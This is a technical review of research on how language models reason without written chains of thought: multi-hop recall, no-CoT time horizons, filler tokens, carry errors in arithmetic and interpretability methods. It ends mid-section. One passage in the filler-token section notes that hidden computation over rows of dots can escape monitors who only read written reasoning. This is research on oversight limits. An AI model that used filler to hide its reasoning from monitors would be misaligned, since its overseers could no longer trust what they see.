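A number seems to be an especially difficult bridge. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues asked questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" without recalling 1984, just because the actress and the country often appear together. The researchers therefore removed questions whose first and last terms might have appeared together in the training data.

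On questions where the models could recall both single facts, the best models chained them in 80% of cases when the bridge was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year. One plausible explanation is that many facts are associated directly with a country's name, whereas a year has to be exact to be useful for looking up the next fact. Probes that recover dates from names are typically off by decades, and an error that large would make the lookup fail. Nearly all of Greenblatt's chains pass through a number, so Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on them suggests that models have improved a lot since the 5% result, though the questions differ.

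### Newer models and looped layers

Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (September 2026) compared two OpenAI models on 24 newly written prompts. In one family of questions, the model has to work out which inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in that person's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The versions differ in how directly they identify the city the airport serves.

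| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with "the longest river through Ulm" for the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 runs of one prompt, which is too few to distinguish 62% from 70%. The decline from top to bottom is much clearer. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. The interface showed no reasoning tokens for any run.

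Astra may have an advantage in how it uses its layers. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes it as a looped transformer, a network that sends its state through some of the same layers more than once. A number computed on the first round can then re-enter the early layers on the next, and those layers may store the fact the model needs. This resembles back-patching, except that the network does it on every question and without knowing the answer.

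Subramani suggests that these repeated chances to recall facts explain much of the improvement, even if looping at most doubles the depth. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, calls looping a tiny change and doubts that it accounts for Astra's quality. Comparing Astra with Sol doesn't show who is right, because the two models probably differ in many other ways. It would be better to train the same network with and without the loop, then compare the two versions on chains of facts they must recall and chains of facts written in the prompt. If repeated access to stored facts is the reason for the improvement, looping should help more when the facts must be recalled.

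### Intermediate results in written expressions

A written expression such as "2 + 3 * 3 =" also requires steps in order, but no recall. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues studied Llama 3.2-3B with the logit lens and often found the intermediate result, 9. To see which part of the network produces it, they applied the lens after attention and again after the MLP at the layer where the number first became the top token. In every case, it reached the top only after the MLP, as we would expect if MLPs do the multiplication.

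Their other evidence is weaker. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues found that linear probes could predict the intermediate result well from just after the first layer, long before the lens showed it. But a probe that has only the two operands can do this too. For all products of two numbers from 1 to 9, the best prediction of the form $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ is $5a + 5b - 25$. The products have a variance of 377.8, and this formula accounts for 333.3 of it, so

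$$R^2 = \frac{333.3}{377.8} = 0.88$$

without any multiplication. A high score in an early layer therefore says little about whether the model has computed the product.

The researchers also tried to change the order of operations. In "3 + 4 * 5 =", they swapped individual coordinates between the states at "+" and "*" and looked for those that most raised the logit of 35, the answer when the addition comes first. Swapping the most effective coordinates together made the wrong-order answer the top token in several problems. An answer of 35 suggests a change of order, because exchanging the two operators would give 3 * 4 + 5 = 17. But they had chosen the coordinates for their effect on the wrong-order answer, and the model might have reached it in some other way.

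None of these experiments changed the intermediate value. If the model uses the product 9 to compute "2 + 3 * 3 =", replacing that 9 with 12 should change the answer from 11 to 14. This test is needed because Llama-3-8B can add three numbers without a partial sum at the earlier positions, so a model may not need an intermediate result even when it can be read from the activations.

### How long a task fits without written reasoning

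Counting hops works only for questions that divide into clear steps. A broader measure is the time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, 2026) reports time horizons for 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. The study used 43 sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and did not let the models reason in writing before answering.

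For some tasks they had human completion times, and for others they ran small trials. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest from examples. They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate, which we can write as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the horizon and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the success rate is 50%.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes (95% interval: 0.84 to 62 minutes). Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (interval: 167 to 691 days). To check these results without relying on human times, Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that another model, o3-mini, needed for a correct answer. By that measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens and the doubling time was 437 days.

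These results look less impressive than earlier ones. In December 2025, Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* reported a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the older Opus 4.5 and a doubling time of nine months. The difference is probably due to the tasks, because Greenblatt used only fairly easy competition mathematics, whereas the later study also included areas where models do worse without written reasoning. The human times aren't equivalent either. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical participant in the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. These students are faster than most people, which would make the horizon shorter, so the choice of tasks must have had the larger effect unless the time estimates were too high.

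The growth rates are compatible, since nine months is about 274 days and Ward and colleagues found doubling times from 246 to 387 days when they analyzed each area separately. The half-minute gap between the horizons is far smaller than the interval for GPT-5.5.

GPT-6 Astra scored too high on the existing tasks for its time horizon to be measured reliably. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, it scored at least 98% on ten of 37 sets of tasks, including perfect accuracy on chained lookups of up to ten hops, where GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. The fitted curve was so flat that it gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes. Their overall estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, most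 likely 15 to 40 minutes.

The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and the curve behind it is still shallow. With $h = 18.7$ minutes and $k = 0.554$, Astra would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about a minute and a half. Among the 16 sets of tasks that still gave a usable curve, the median horizon was two to three minutes, though this leaves out the sets Astra had nearly solved.

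The time a person needs to answer a question is also a poor guide to the number of serial steps it requires. Astra often failed chained questions that Subramani thinks people who know the relevant facts could each answer in under two minutes. A long sum or a search through many cases can take a person much longer, but a network can do parts of it in parallel. Getting from Einstein's birth city to an element takes a person little time, but each lookup depends on the result of the previous one.

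## Filler tokens as extra room for hidden calculation

Many of the best scores on questions about several facts came from prompts with filler tokens, such as dots or a count from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it can't contain hints. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro still answered nearly twice as many three-hop questions correctly with filler as without it.

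### More positions, the same number of layers

A transformer processes a filler token, such as a dot, like any other token. Each dot has its own internal state, which passes through every layer and can take in information from the question through attention. The last position can then use attention to retrieve information from the dots. In "The atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died is", only "Euler" and the few positions after it have access to both operands. Adding ten dots after the question gives the model ten more such positions. One dot could hold 92 and another 76, so the two numbers wouldn't have to share a single vector.

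Filler tokens don't add layers, however. In DeepSeek V3, an open model with 61 layers, 100 dots add 6,100 updates to internal states (one per dot per layer), but steps that each need the previous result must still fit within 61 layers. Unlike the tokens in a chain of thought, filler tokens are the same whatever the model has computed, so they can't carry a result back to the first layer.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, showed that an idealized transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the problems in the class TC⁰ and no others, if the number of padding tokens can grow as a polynomial in the input length $n$. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows polynomially and gates can compute the majority value of their inputs.

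The proof uses padding as storage, with one token for each of the $n^k$ possible combinations of $k$ positions in an input of length $n$. Suppose the task is to decide whether a list of 20 numbers contains three that add up to 100. With 20³ = 8,000 padding tokens, the model can check every combination at the same time, one per token. The last position then only has to determine whether any check succeeded.

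Adding more padding never takes the transformer beyond TC⁰, but repeating some of its layers more times as the input grows probably does. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as extra workspace and repeated layers as extra sequential depth. According to *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025), filler is strictly less powerful than a chain of thought. These results describe what happens as inputs grow, so they don't determine how many hops a particular model can handle.

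They also don't explain why filler helps with chains of facts, which need depth. Perhaps two or three lookups fit into the available layers but often fail, and extra positions make each lookup more reliable. Models still failed at four hops, which could be due to limited depth or to errors that accumulate from hop to hop.

### From no effect to a clear gain

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with dots and saw no benefit, according to *Reading Between the Dots*. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers can learn to use filler tokens, but only with training designed for this purpose.

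Greenblatt (2025) reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that newer models benefit without such training. The tests used 907 mostly easy competition problems and generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new problem, followed by either a count up to some number or further copies of the problem. The model then had to answer immediately.

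| Model | Problems | Neither | Filler | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Competition | 46–47% | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | Competition | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4 | Competition | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

Claude Opus 3, from 2024, was the first model with a measurable gain. Gemini's drop to 31.8% may come from how the test was scored. Greenblatt marked responses with visible reasoning as wrong, and Gemini models show their reasoning much more often with some amounts of filler.

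Opus 4.5 gets most of the benefit from the first few dozen filler tokens. On the competition problems, it scored 49.0% with a count to 30, 51.0% with a count to 300 and 50.2% with a count to 3,000. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as counting.

Repeating the problem also adds positions, but it gets around the causal mask as well. In a second copy of the uranium question, the position at "uranium" can attend to "Euler" in the first copy. Merrill and Sabharwal prove a related result that, with enough padding, a transformer whose positions attend only backwards can reproduce one in which every position attends to the whole input. Getting around the mask may partly explain why Qwen3 gained from repeats but not clearly from filler.

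The prompt told the model that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem", so the gain might have come from this wording. After a reader raised a similar objection, Greenblatt tested Opus 4.5 on the competition problems with other wordings.

| Prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as distractors | 51.1% |
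| Filler promised but left out | 45.8% |

The gain therefore depends on the tokens, not the explanation, and on where they appear in the prompt. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, asked Opus 4.5 to multiply four-digit numbers. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7%, but repeating it before the question raised accuracy only to 73.4%. We would expect this if the model uses the filler positions to process the question, because filler placed before the question can't attend to it.

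### What the dots contain

Accuracy alone doesn't show what happens at the filler positions, and outside researchers can't inspect the internal states of Claude or Gemini. *Reading Between the Dots*, published in July 2026, therefore studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The table shows their accuracy without filler and with one of the more effective amounts of filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
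|---|---|---|---|
| One recalled number plus a written one | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two recalled numbers | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a recalled name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Chained equations | If b = 50 and c = 2b − 21, what is 2c − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

(Kimi K2 received easier equations. The real ones also include variables that don't matter for the answer.)

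Counting filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy only slightly on questions with two recalled numbers. Since it corrected 135 of 1,500 answers, it must also have made many correct answers wrong.

With filler, the position that produces the answer reads the question less directly. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, it normally gives the question 15.8% of its attention. With ten dots, it gives the question 3% to 4% and the dots 13%. The dots in turn read the question and one another, so information can pass from the question through the dots to the answer. (Most of the remaining attention goes to the instructions and the solved examples.)

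To see what the dots hold, the researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and position and compared only numeric tokens. They counted how often the highest-scoring number was exactly the right one. A match means that the right number beat all other numbers, though some word may have scored higher still. For sums of two atomic numbers with ten dots, DeepSeek V3 answered 244 of 1,000 questions correctly. On those, the values were most readable in these places:

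| Value | Position | Layer | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | The label "Filler:" | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second atomic number | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | Where the answer begins | 59 | 88.5% |

The operands are more informative than the sum because the model never prints them. By layer 59 it is about to print the sum, so a match for the sum there nearly repeats its output. Without filler, the lens shows the operands only weakly and doesn't separate them by position. The Jacobian lens found all three values in the same places, with match rates within two percentage points.

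When the model answered wrongly, it often seems to have recalled both operands and then failed to add them. In readings pooled across all the filler positions, the two operands were the top two numbers in 55% of wrong cases and 34% of correct ones. The sum was among the top two in 2% of wrong cases and 22% of correct ones.

Part of this contrast is expected, because a model that is about to print a wrong number is less likely to represent the right one. The operands also rank higher when the sum doesn't take one of the top places. But the operands' presence does show that many failures happen after the model has recalled them. On questions about capitals, though, the capital's name was among the top two words in Kimi K2 in 58% of correct cases but only 42% of wrong ones, so the model sometimes failed to recall the name at all.

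### Swapping the dots between questions

In attention, each position has a key, which determines how much attention it gets, and a value, which is the information other positions receive from it. To test whether the answer depends on the dots, the researchers replaced the keys and values at the dots, in every layer, with those from another question. They left the keys and values of the question itself unchanged.

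Suppose the question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), and the new dots come from a question asking for Euler's age at death plus 93 (169). If the model uses the information in the dots, 169 should become more likely. In 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among possible next tokens, and the model printed it in 13% of cases.

For two recalled numbers, the experiment used 50 dots and pairs of questions that differed in only one chemical element. The dots and their label made up 53 filler positions. The lens often revealed the first atomic number at 12 of them. Transplanting only those 12 produced 93% of the effect of transplanting all 53, while transplanting the other 41 had little effect. For the second number, transplanting 16 positions produced 85% of the full effect, so in both cases the lens had found the positions that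 mattered.

These tests show that the answer depends on question-specific information in the dots, but not that this information is a number. A dot could hold the name "Euler" instead of, or along with, his age, 76, and a transplant would move whatever the dot held. Later layers might then look up the age from the name.

The chained equations are better evidence because they involve no names to look up. In the table's example, the model starts with 50 and has to compute 100, 79 (the middle value), 158 and finally 129. After a transplant from a problem with a different middle value, that problem's answer rose from 236th to 15th place, and the model printed it in 6.4% of cases. The dots are more likely to have carried the middle value than the starting number, since the middle value was among the top five numbers in 95% of cases and the starting number in only 22%. Swapping only the directions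 that encode the middle value would be a cleaner test.

### Spread-out computation, not a hidden derivation

The researchers also used the equations to compare filler with written reasoning. Without filler, the values appear at the answer position in the order of the calculation, with 100 in earlier layers than 158. With 25 dots, they appear in the same layer order but across many positions. When the model writes out its reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it. *Reading Between the Dots* concludes that computation over filler looks more like the usual single pass, spread over more positions, than like a written derivation.

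This comparison is visual and covers one task, but the conclusion is plausible because dots don't let the model start again from the first layer. The comparison doesn't explain why spreading out the same steps nearly doubles the accuracy.

Kimi K2.5, a later model that its developer trained to reason in writing, can also write the dots itself instead of getting them from the user. It followed the required format in 927 of 1,300 attempts at the equations. In those attempts, its accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25.

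The researchers then tried to recover hidden values without knowing them in advance. They pooled the lens's readings over all filler positions, subtracted what was common to all questions, and gave the top 50 tokens to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For DeepSeek V3's correct sums of two atomic numbers, the top two numbers in the list were the two operands in 35% of cases, while Sonnet identified both operands in 82%. Sonnet's own knowledge contributed to this figure, since the lists also contained element names. When the researchers replaced the true operands with random numbers, Sonnet still identified both in 39% of cases. People who monitor models by reading their written reasoning can therefore miss a calculation that accompanies a row of dots, although on simple tasks much of it can be recovered from the internal states.

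### Other explanations for the gain

Filler could also help without doing any work on the question. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, point out that extra tokens take some attention away from the original prompt. The output of attention at a meaningful word then becomes roughly

$$\text{new output} = \lambda \cdot \text{old output} + b$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of attention that the original tokens keep and $b$ is what the filler adds. If the filler takes 10% of the attention, $\lambda$ is 0.9. In the first layer's MLP, this change leaves fewer activations near zero. Shi and colleagues obtained similar gains without filler by moving near-zero activations outward directly.

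This is unlikely to explain the results for Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek V3, because Shi and colleagues put their filler before the question, and filler in that position gave those two models little or no benefit. The largest gain Shi and colleagues found from filler was also modest, at 5.2 percentage points on a 30-problem competition, or fewer than two problems.

An experiment by Baherwani and colleagues poses a more serious challenge to the idea that filler gives a model room to calculate. Qwen3-235B got 57.3% of four-digit multiplications right without filler or examples, and 60.9% with counting filler. When they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, accuracy was still 60.7%. The filler couldn't have computed anything about the question, so the gain of about three points must have another cause, perhaps a shift in attention or in the positions of later tokens.

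The content of the filler also matters, which wouldn't be expected if filler only provided extra room. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, including prime numbers, animals and colors. For Qwen3-235B, the kinds that lowered multiplication accuracy most without examples raised it most with five or ten examples. For Qwen3.5-397B, a list of animals lowered accuracy from 90.6% to zero because the model stopped giving short answers. Opus 4.5 was less sensitive to the kind of filler and gained from almost all of them.

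They also studied Qwen3-235B's internal states as it counted the variables in short programs, a task on which animal names helped much more as filler than Fibonacci numbers. Replacing the states at the Fibonacci numbers with those from the animal names recovered over 90% of the difference in the first 30 or so of the 94 layers. This is partly trivial, since replacing the earliest states is almost the same as replacing the words. The later decline is more informative. Recovery fell to 54% at layer 50 and below zero at layer 70, which suggests that other positions had already received the relevant information from the filler by then.

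Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested smaller models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions. The smallest models gained the most from filler, up to 12.4 percentage points, whereas the weakest models in Greenblatt's tests gained almost nothing. Jang and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the answer letters, so filler might have helped by weakening a preference for certain letters.

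Some gains are also inflated. Baherwani and colleagues report that filler raised Opus 4.6's accuracy on arithmetic expressions from 61.7% to 91.7%. But they discarded the responses in which the model wrote out its reasoning, about 90% of the total, so the remaining problems were probably easier. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve on the arithmetic test because it got 99.8% right without filler.

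The effect therefore probably has several causes. For sums of recalled facts, a general shift in attention can't explain why dots from a question about Euler push the answer toward Euler's sum. Those dots must carry information about the question, though this may not account for the whole gain. Blocking DeepSeek V3's dots from attending to the question would test this. If accuracy on sums with one recalled number fell from 72% to 54%, the gain would depend on the model using the dots to process the question.

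It is also unclear how models learn to use filler. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning on problems that included filler. The model developed strong preferences for certain kinds of filler, such as colors and fruits for multiplication, but after training it did no better with filler than without.

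## How an internal result becomes printed digits

After a model adds 92 and 76, it still has to print 168. If its vocabulary has a token for 168, it can do this in one step by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its exact last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does for 36 + 59. A model that prints one digit at a time has to choose the "1" first.

This left-to-right order is awkward for addition because carries start at the right. It causes little trouble for 168, where the tens add up to 9 + 7 = 16, so the first digit is 1 whether or not the units carry. In other sums, the first digit depends on whether the units carry.

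### A carry from two columns away

In 147 + 255, the hundreds add up to 3, the tens to 9 and the units to 12. The units carry 1 into the tens, which makes 10, and the tens carry 1 into the hundreds, so the answer is 402. A model that used only the hundreds and tens could not determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models have this weakness. Under their rule, a model estimates the carry only from $t$, the sum of the digits in the next column, and picks at random from

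$$\left\{\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor\right\}$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest carry that could reach that column. With two numbers, $c_{\max}$ is 1 and the options differ only when $t = 9$. With four numbers it is 3, and they differ whenever $t$ ends in 7, 8 or 9. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, for example, the tens add up to 28, so the carry could be 2 or 3.

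They tested the rule with 100 sums of each kind on Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which print one digit per token. The table shows how often the first digit was right.

| Example | Sum of the tens digits | Carry into the hundreds | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 252 + 163 | 11 | 1 | 100% | 99% |
| 246 + 155 | 9 | 1 (from the units) | 77% | 81% |
| 256 + 142 | 9 | 0 | 71% | 86% |

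The errors occur where the rule predicts them, but there are fewer than it predicts. Without information about the units, a model couldn't tell sums like 246 + 155 from sums like 256 + 142. If it guessed a carry 77% of the time, it would get 77% of the first kind right and 23% of the second. The two scores would add up to 100% at any guessing rate. The actual scores add up to 148% for Mistral and 167% for Gemma.

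The overall scores also suggest that the limit is less strict than the rule implies. With random digits, a column sum of 9 comes up 10% of the time, and the rule would get about 95% of first digits right. Gemma did better, getting 97.1% right without an example in the prompt and 98.0% with one. Baeumel and colleagues calculate a prediction of 97.4%, close to what they measured, but they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely.

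The continuous carry estimate that Wen and colleagues propose for Qwen3-4B could explain this. For 147 + 255, the estimated carry into the first digit is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, just above the 1 needed for a carry. They found that errors were concentrated where the estimate was near a whole number, as if it had random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, 1.02 would fall below 1 about 34% of the time. For 147 + 293, the estimate is 1.40, so the noise would almost never change the carry.

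Noise of this size would look like limited lookahead. When a model adds two numbers, the column two places to the right contributes at most 0.18 to the estimate, and the column three places to the right contributes at most 0.018, which is well below the noise. The model would therefore use the first column to the right reliably, the second partially, and the rest hardly at all.

Two results from Qwen3-4B support this account. When Wen and colleagues pushed final-layer states from one carry toward the next, the printed digit changed, and states already near the boundary needed a smaller push. They also recomputed each digit from a probe's readings of the column sum and the carry. Accuracy was 96.0% when they supplied the true carry and 90.5% when they supplied the true column sum, so the carry is the less reliable of the two.

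Two studies also provide some evidence about which components handle carries. Baeumel and colleagues later reported a circuit that brings in the carry from the next column, and confirmed its role by intervening on it. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (2025), Wang, Chen and colleagues found several attention heads in the middle layers that each handle carries of a different length, which would let the model look ahead more than one column.

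A wrong first digit also affects the digits after it. For 246 + 155 = 401, a model that has printed "3" tends to complete the number as 391 rather than 301. This makes the middle digit wrong too, but 391 is closer than 301 to the correct answer.

### Digits in chunks of three

Llama 3 8B reads and prints up to three digits per token. It got at least 99% of the first digits right in every row of the table, since it can produce a sum like 402 in one step. With longer numbers, the problem returns at the boundary between tokens. For 111382 + 111634 = 223016, the model prints "223" first. The last digit of that token depends on a carry that starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds, where 3 + 6 = 9. Baeumel and colleagues found that Llama's accuracy on this digit dropped sharply for such sums. The model can add 382 and 634 on their own, but it doesn't seem to do so reliably before it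 prints the first token.

The direction in which digits are grouped also affects accuracy. Some tokenizers group from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. Both begin with the chunk 123, which stands for 1.23 million in the first number and 12.3 million in the second. Commas can force grouping from the right, giving 1, 234, 567 and 12, 345, 678, so that the chunks line up by place value. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024) tested this on 300 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits. Adding commas raised accuracy from 50.3% to 97% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 28.3% to 100% for Claude 2.1.

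Newer models make related mistakes on longer numbers. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several models, mostly from 2025, to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and to write only the answer. (Some of these models may have reasoned before answering.) Two kinds of error explained 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

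- In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted by some digits.
- In a close carry error, it carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10.

Most of GPT-5's errors were misalignment errors, and it was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so other lengths leave a shorter token at the end. But models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall. Long tokens may therefore help with alignment as long as they are all the same length.

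Close carry errors seem to occur nearly independently. If each close carry fails with probability $p$, the model gets a sum with $n$ of them right with probability $(1-p)^n$. About one column in five is a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. With $p$ = 5%, the model would get about 46% of such sums right.

### When the answer becomes readable

Several researchers have tried to find the layer at which an answer appears. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained linear probes on the last position of addition prompts in the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct and also applied the logit lens.

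| What the tool reads | Layer |
|---|---|
| Whether the larger number comes first, second, or both are equal | Near 100% by 14 |
| The carries | Near 100% by 19 |
| The sum, among ten neighboring values | Near 100% from 19 |
| Each digit of a three-digit sum | High after 28 |
| The answer as the lens's top token | First at 23 to 31, most often 30 |

The sum becomes readable before its digits, which is odd, but the gap may come from the design of the tests. The probe for the sum only had to distinguish values within a range such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit, and it had 4,000 examples for each range. The digit probes had 1,000 examples spread over all three-digit sums.

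Yan acknowledges that all of this evidence shows only what is readable, whether or not the model uses it. Still, the layer 19 result fits the causal evidence from the similar Llama-3.1-8B, where the MLP in layer 18 computes the sum.

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel et al., April 2026) applied the logit lens to GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers. Number tokens gained probability from about layer 9, but at first they were mostly unrelated to the answer. When the numbers and their sum were below 100, the answer appeared as early as layer 26 and became the most probable token around layers 32 to 34. For larger numbers, the answer appeared around layers 35 to 40, and a number became the most probable token only in the last layer.

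These readings are also only diagnostic, and the lens can reveal information well after the model starts using it. In the study's attention swaps, substituting the layer 14 output from a subtraction prompt lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%. So the model was already using the plus sign at that layer, although the lens didn't reliably show a "+" until layer 37.

### Batson's patching experiment

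Joshua Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, compared patching with the lens in Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers and prints one digit per token. He described the experiment in a comment on *Trying to use NLAs to find out how Qwen 2.5 7B does*, a post about putting the model's layer-20 states into words. He ran many prompts such as "For example, 7x24=168" and saved the states at the "=" and at the digits of the answer. He then patched states for a different answer into a prompt, in three versions:

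- the average state over all problems with a given digit in a given place of the answer
- the average state over all problems with the same answer
- the state from a single problem with that answer

Averaging the model's states for 7 × 24, 8 × 21 and 12 × 14 helps separate the answer from the factors. All three products equal 168, so the average keeps what the states share and weakens the information about individual factors.

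At layer 20, patching rarely made the model print the new answer. The effect rose from layer 22 and was complete by layer 24, with slight differences in where it rose across digits and versions. At layer 24, the logit lens output had barely begun to change.

The post also describes linear probes trained on each layer to predict the digit the model would print. At layer 20, the probe's top guess was right 50.8% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right digit 90% of the time. But Batson noted that the probe was about as confident at layer 5, where the model has probably not yet multiplied anything. He suspects that attention spreads information about the factors before the MLPs use it. This information would help a probe even without any multiplication, since, for example, the product's last digit must be even if either factor is even.

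The three measures therefore date different things:

- A probe can succeed as soon as the state contains clues to the answer, because it can do part of the calculation itself.
- A patch succeeds only when the state contains an answer that the later layers can use. If they still read the factors from earlier positions, they can compute the original answer again and override the patch.
- The lens succeeds only when the answer has nearly the form that the output step needs.

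Batson suggests that a change of coordinates might make the answer readable at an earlier layer than the lens does. If so, Qwen has a usable answer by about layer 24, and the last few layers convert it into a token.

### Why multiplication is harder to learn

Multiplication combines more digits than addition does. To compute 23 × 47, we need 3 × 7 = 21 for the last digit, which gives 1 and carries 2. The next digit needs two products and the carry, 2 × 7 + 3 × 4 + 2 = 28, which gives 8 and carries 2 again. Then 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 completes the answer, 1081. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, the total for digit $k$ of the answer is

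$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

and the printed digit is the remainder of $\hat{c}_k$ after division by 10. For two four-digit numbers, the last digit depends on one product. The fourth digit from the right depends on ten, counting those that reach it through carries.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with two layers and four attention heads per layer on four-digit multiplication. They wrote all numbers with the last digit first, so the models could work out each carry before the digit that needs it. With ordinary training, a small model still got less than 1% of the answers right, and a 12-layer model did no better. The small model first learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit of the product, then the third-lowest, but never the other four.

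The same small network reached 100% accuracy with implicit chain of thought. This method starts with written steps in the training examples and removes some of them in each round, until only the question and answer remain. Heads in the first layer each read a pair of digits and store the combination at an earlier position. Heads in the second layer then collect the combinations needed for the next digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues call these stored values partial products. But a first-layer head adds only a weighted sum of the two digits' vectors, so the MLPs presumably have to do the multiplication.

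To test whether missing long-range connections cause the failure, another model was trained without any written steps, but with a reward for making $\hat{c}_k$ readable from two of its heads by a linear probe. It got 99% right, so two layers are enough for the task, but ordinary training on the answers doesn't find the solution.

Some transformers do succeed at multiplication. Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% accuracy after fine-tuning, and Claude Opus 4.5 usually multiplies four-digit numbers correctly even without filler or written reasoning. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) also disputes that multiplication needs long-range connections. When the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby cells, and a 321-parameter model is enough. But language models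 receive numbers as a line of tokens, so they have to learn which distant digits to combine.

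## Translating hidden calculations into words

A linear probe can find only a value that the researcher is already looking for, and the logit lens often misses values before the last layers. In 2026, Anthropic published two tools that can show more of what a state contains. The Jacobian lens turns a state into a ranked list of tokens, and a natural language autoencoder turns it into a few short paragraphs.

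### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats a middle-layer state as if it were a final one. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first corrects for what the remaining layers do to a state on average. A slight change to the state at position $t$ in layer $l$ also changes the final states at $t$ and at later positions $t'$. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these changes. It differs from prompt to prompt, so the researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 passages of text:

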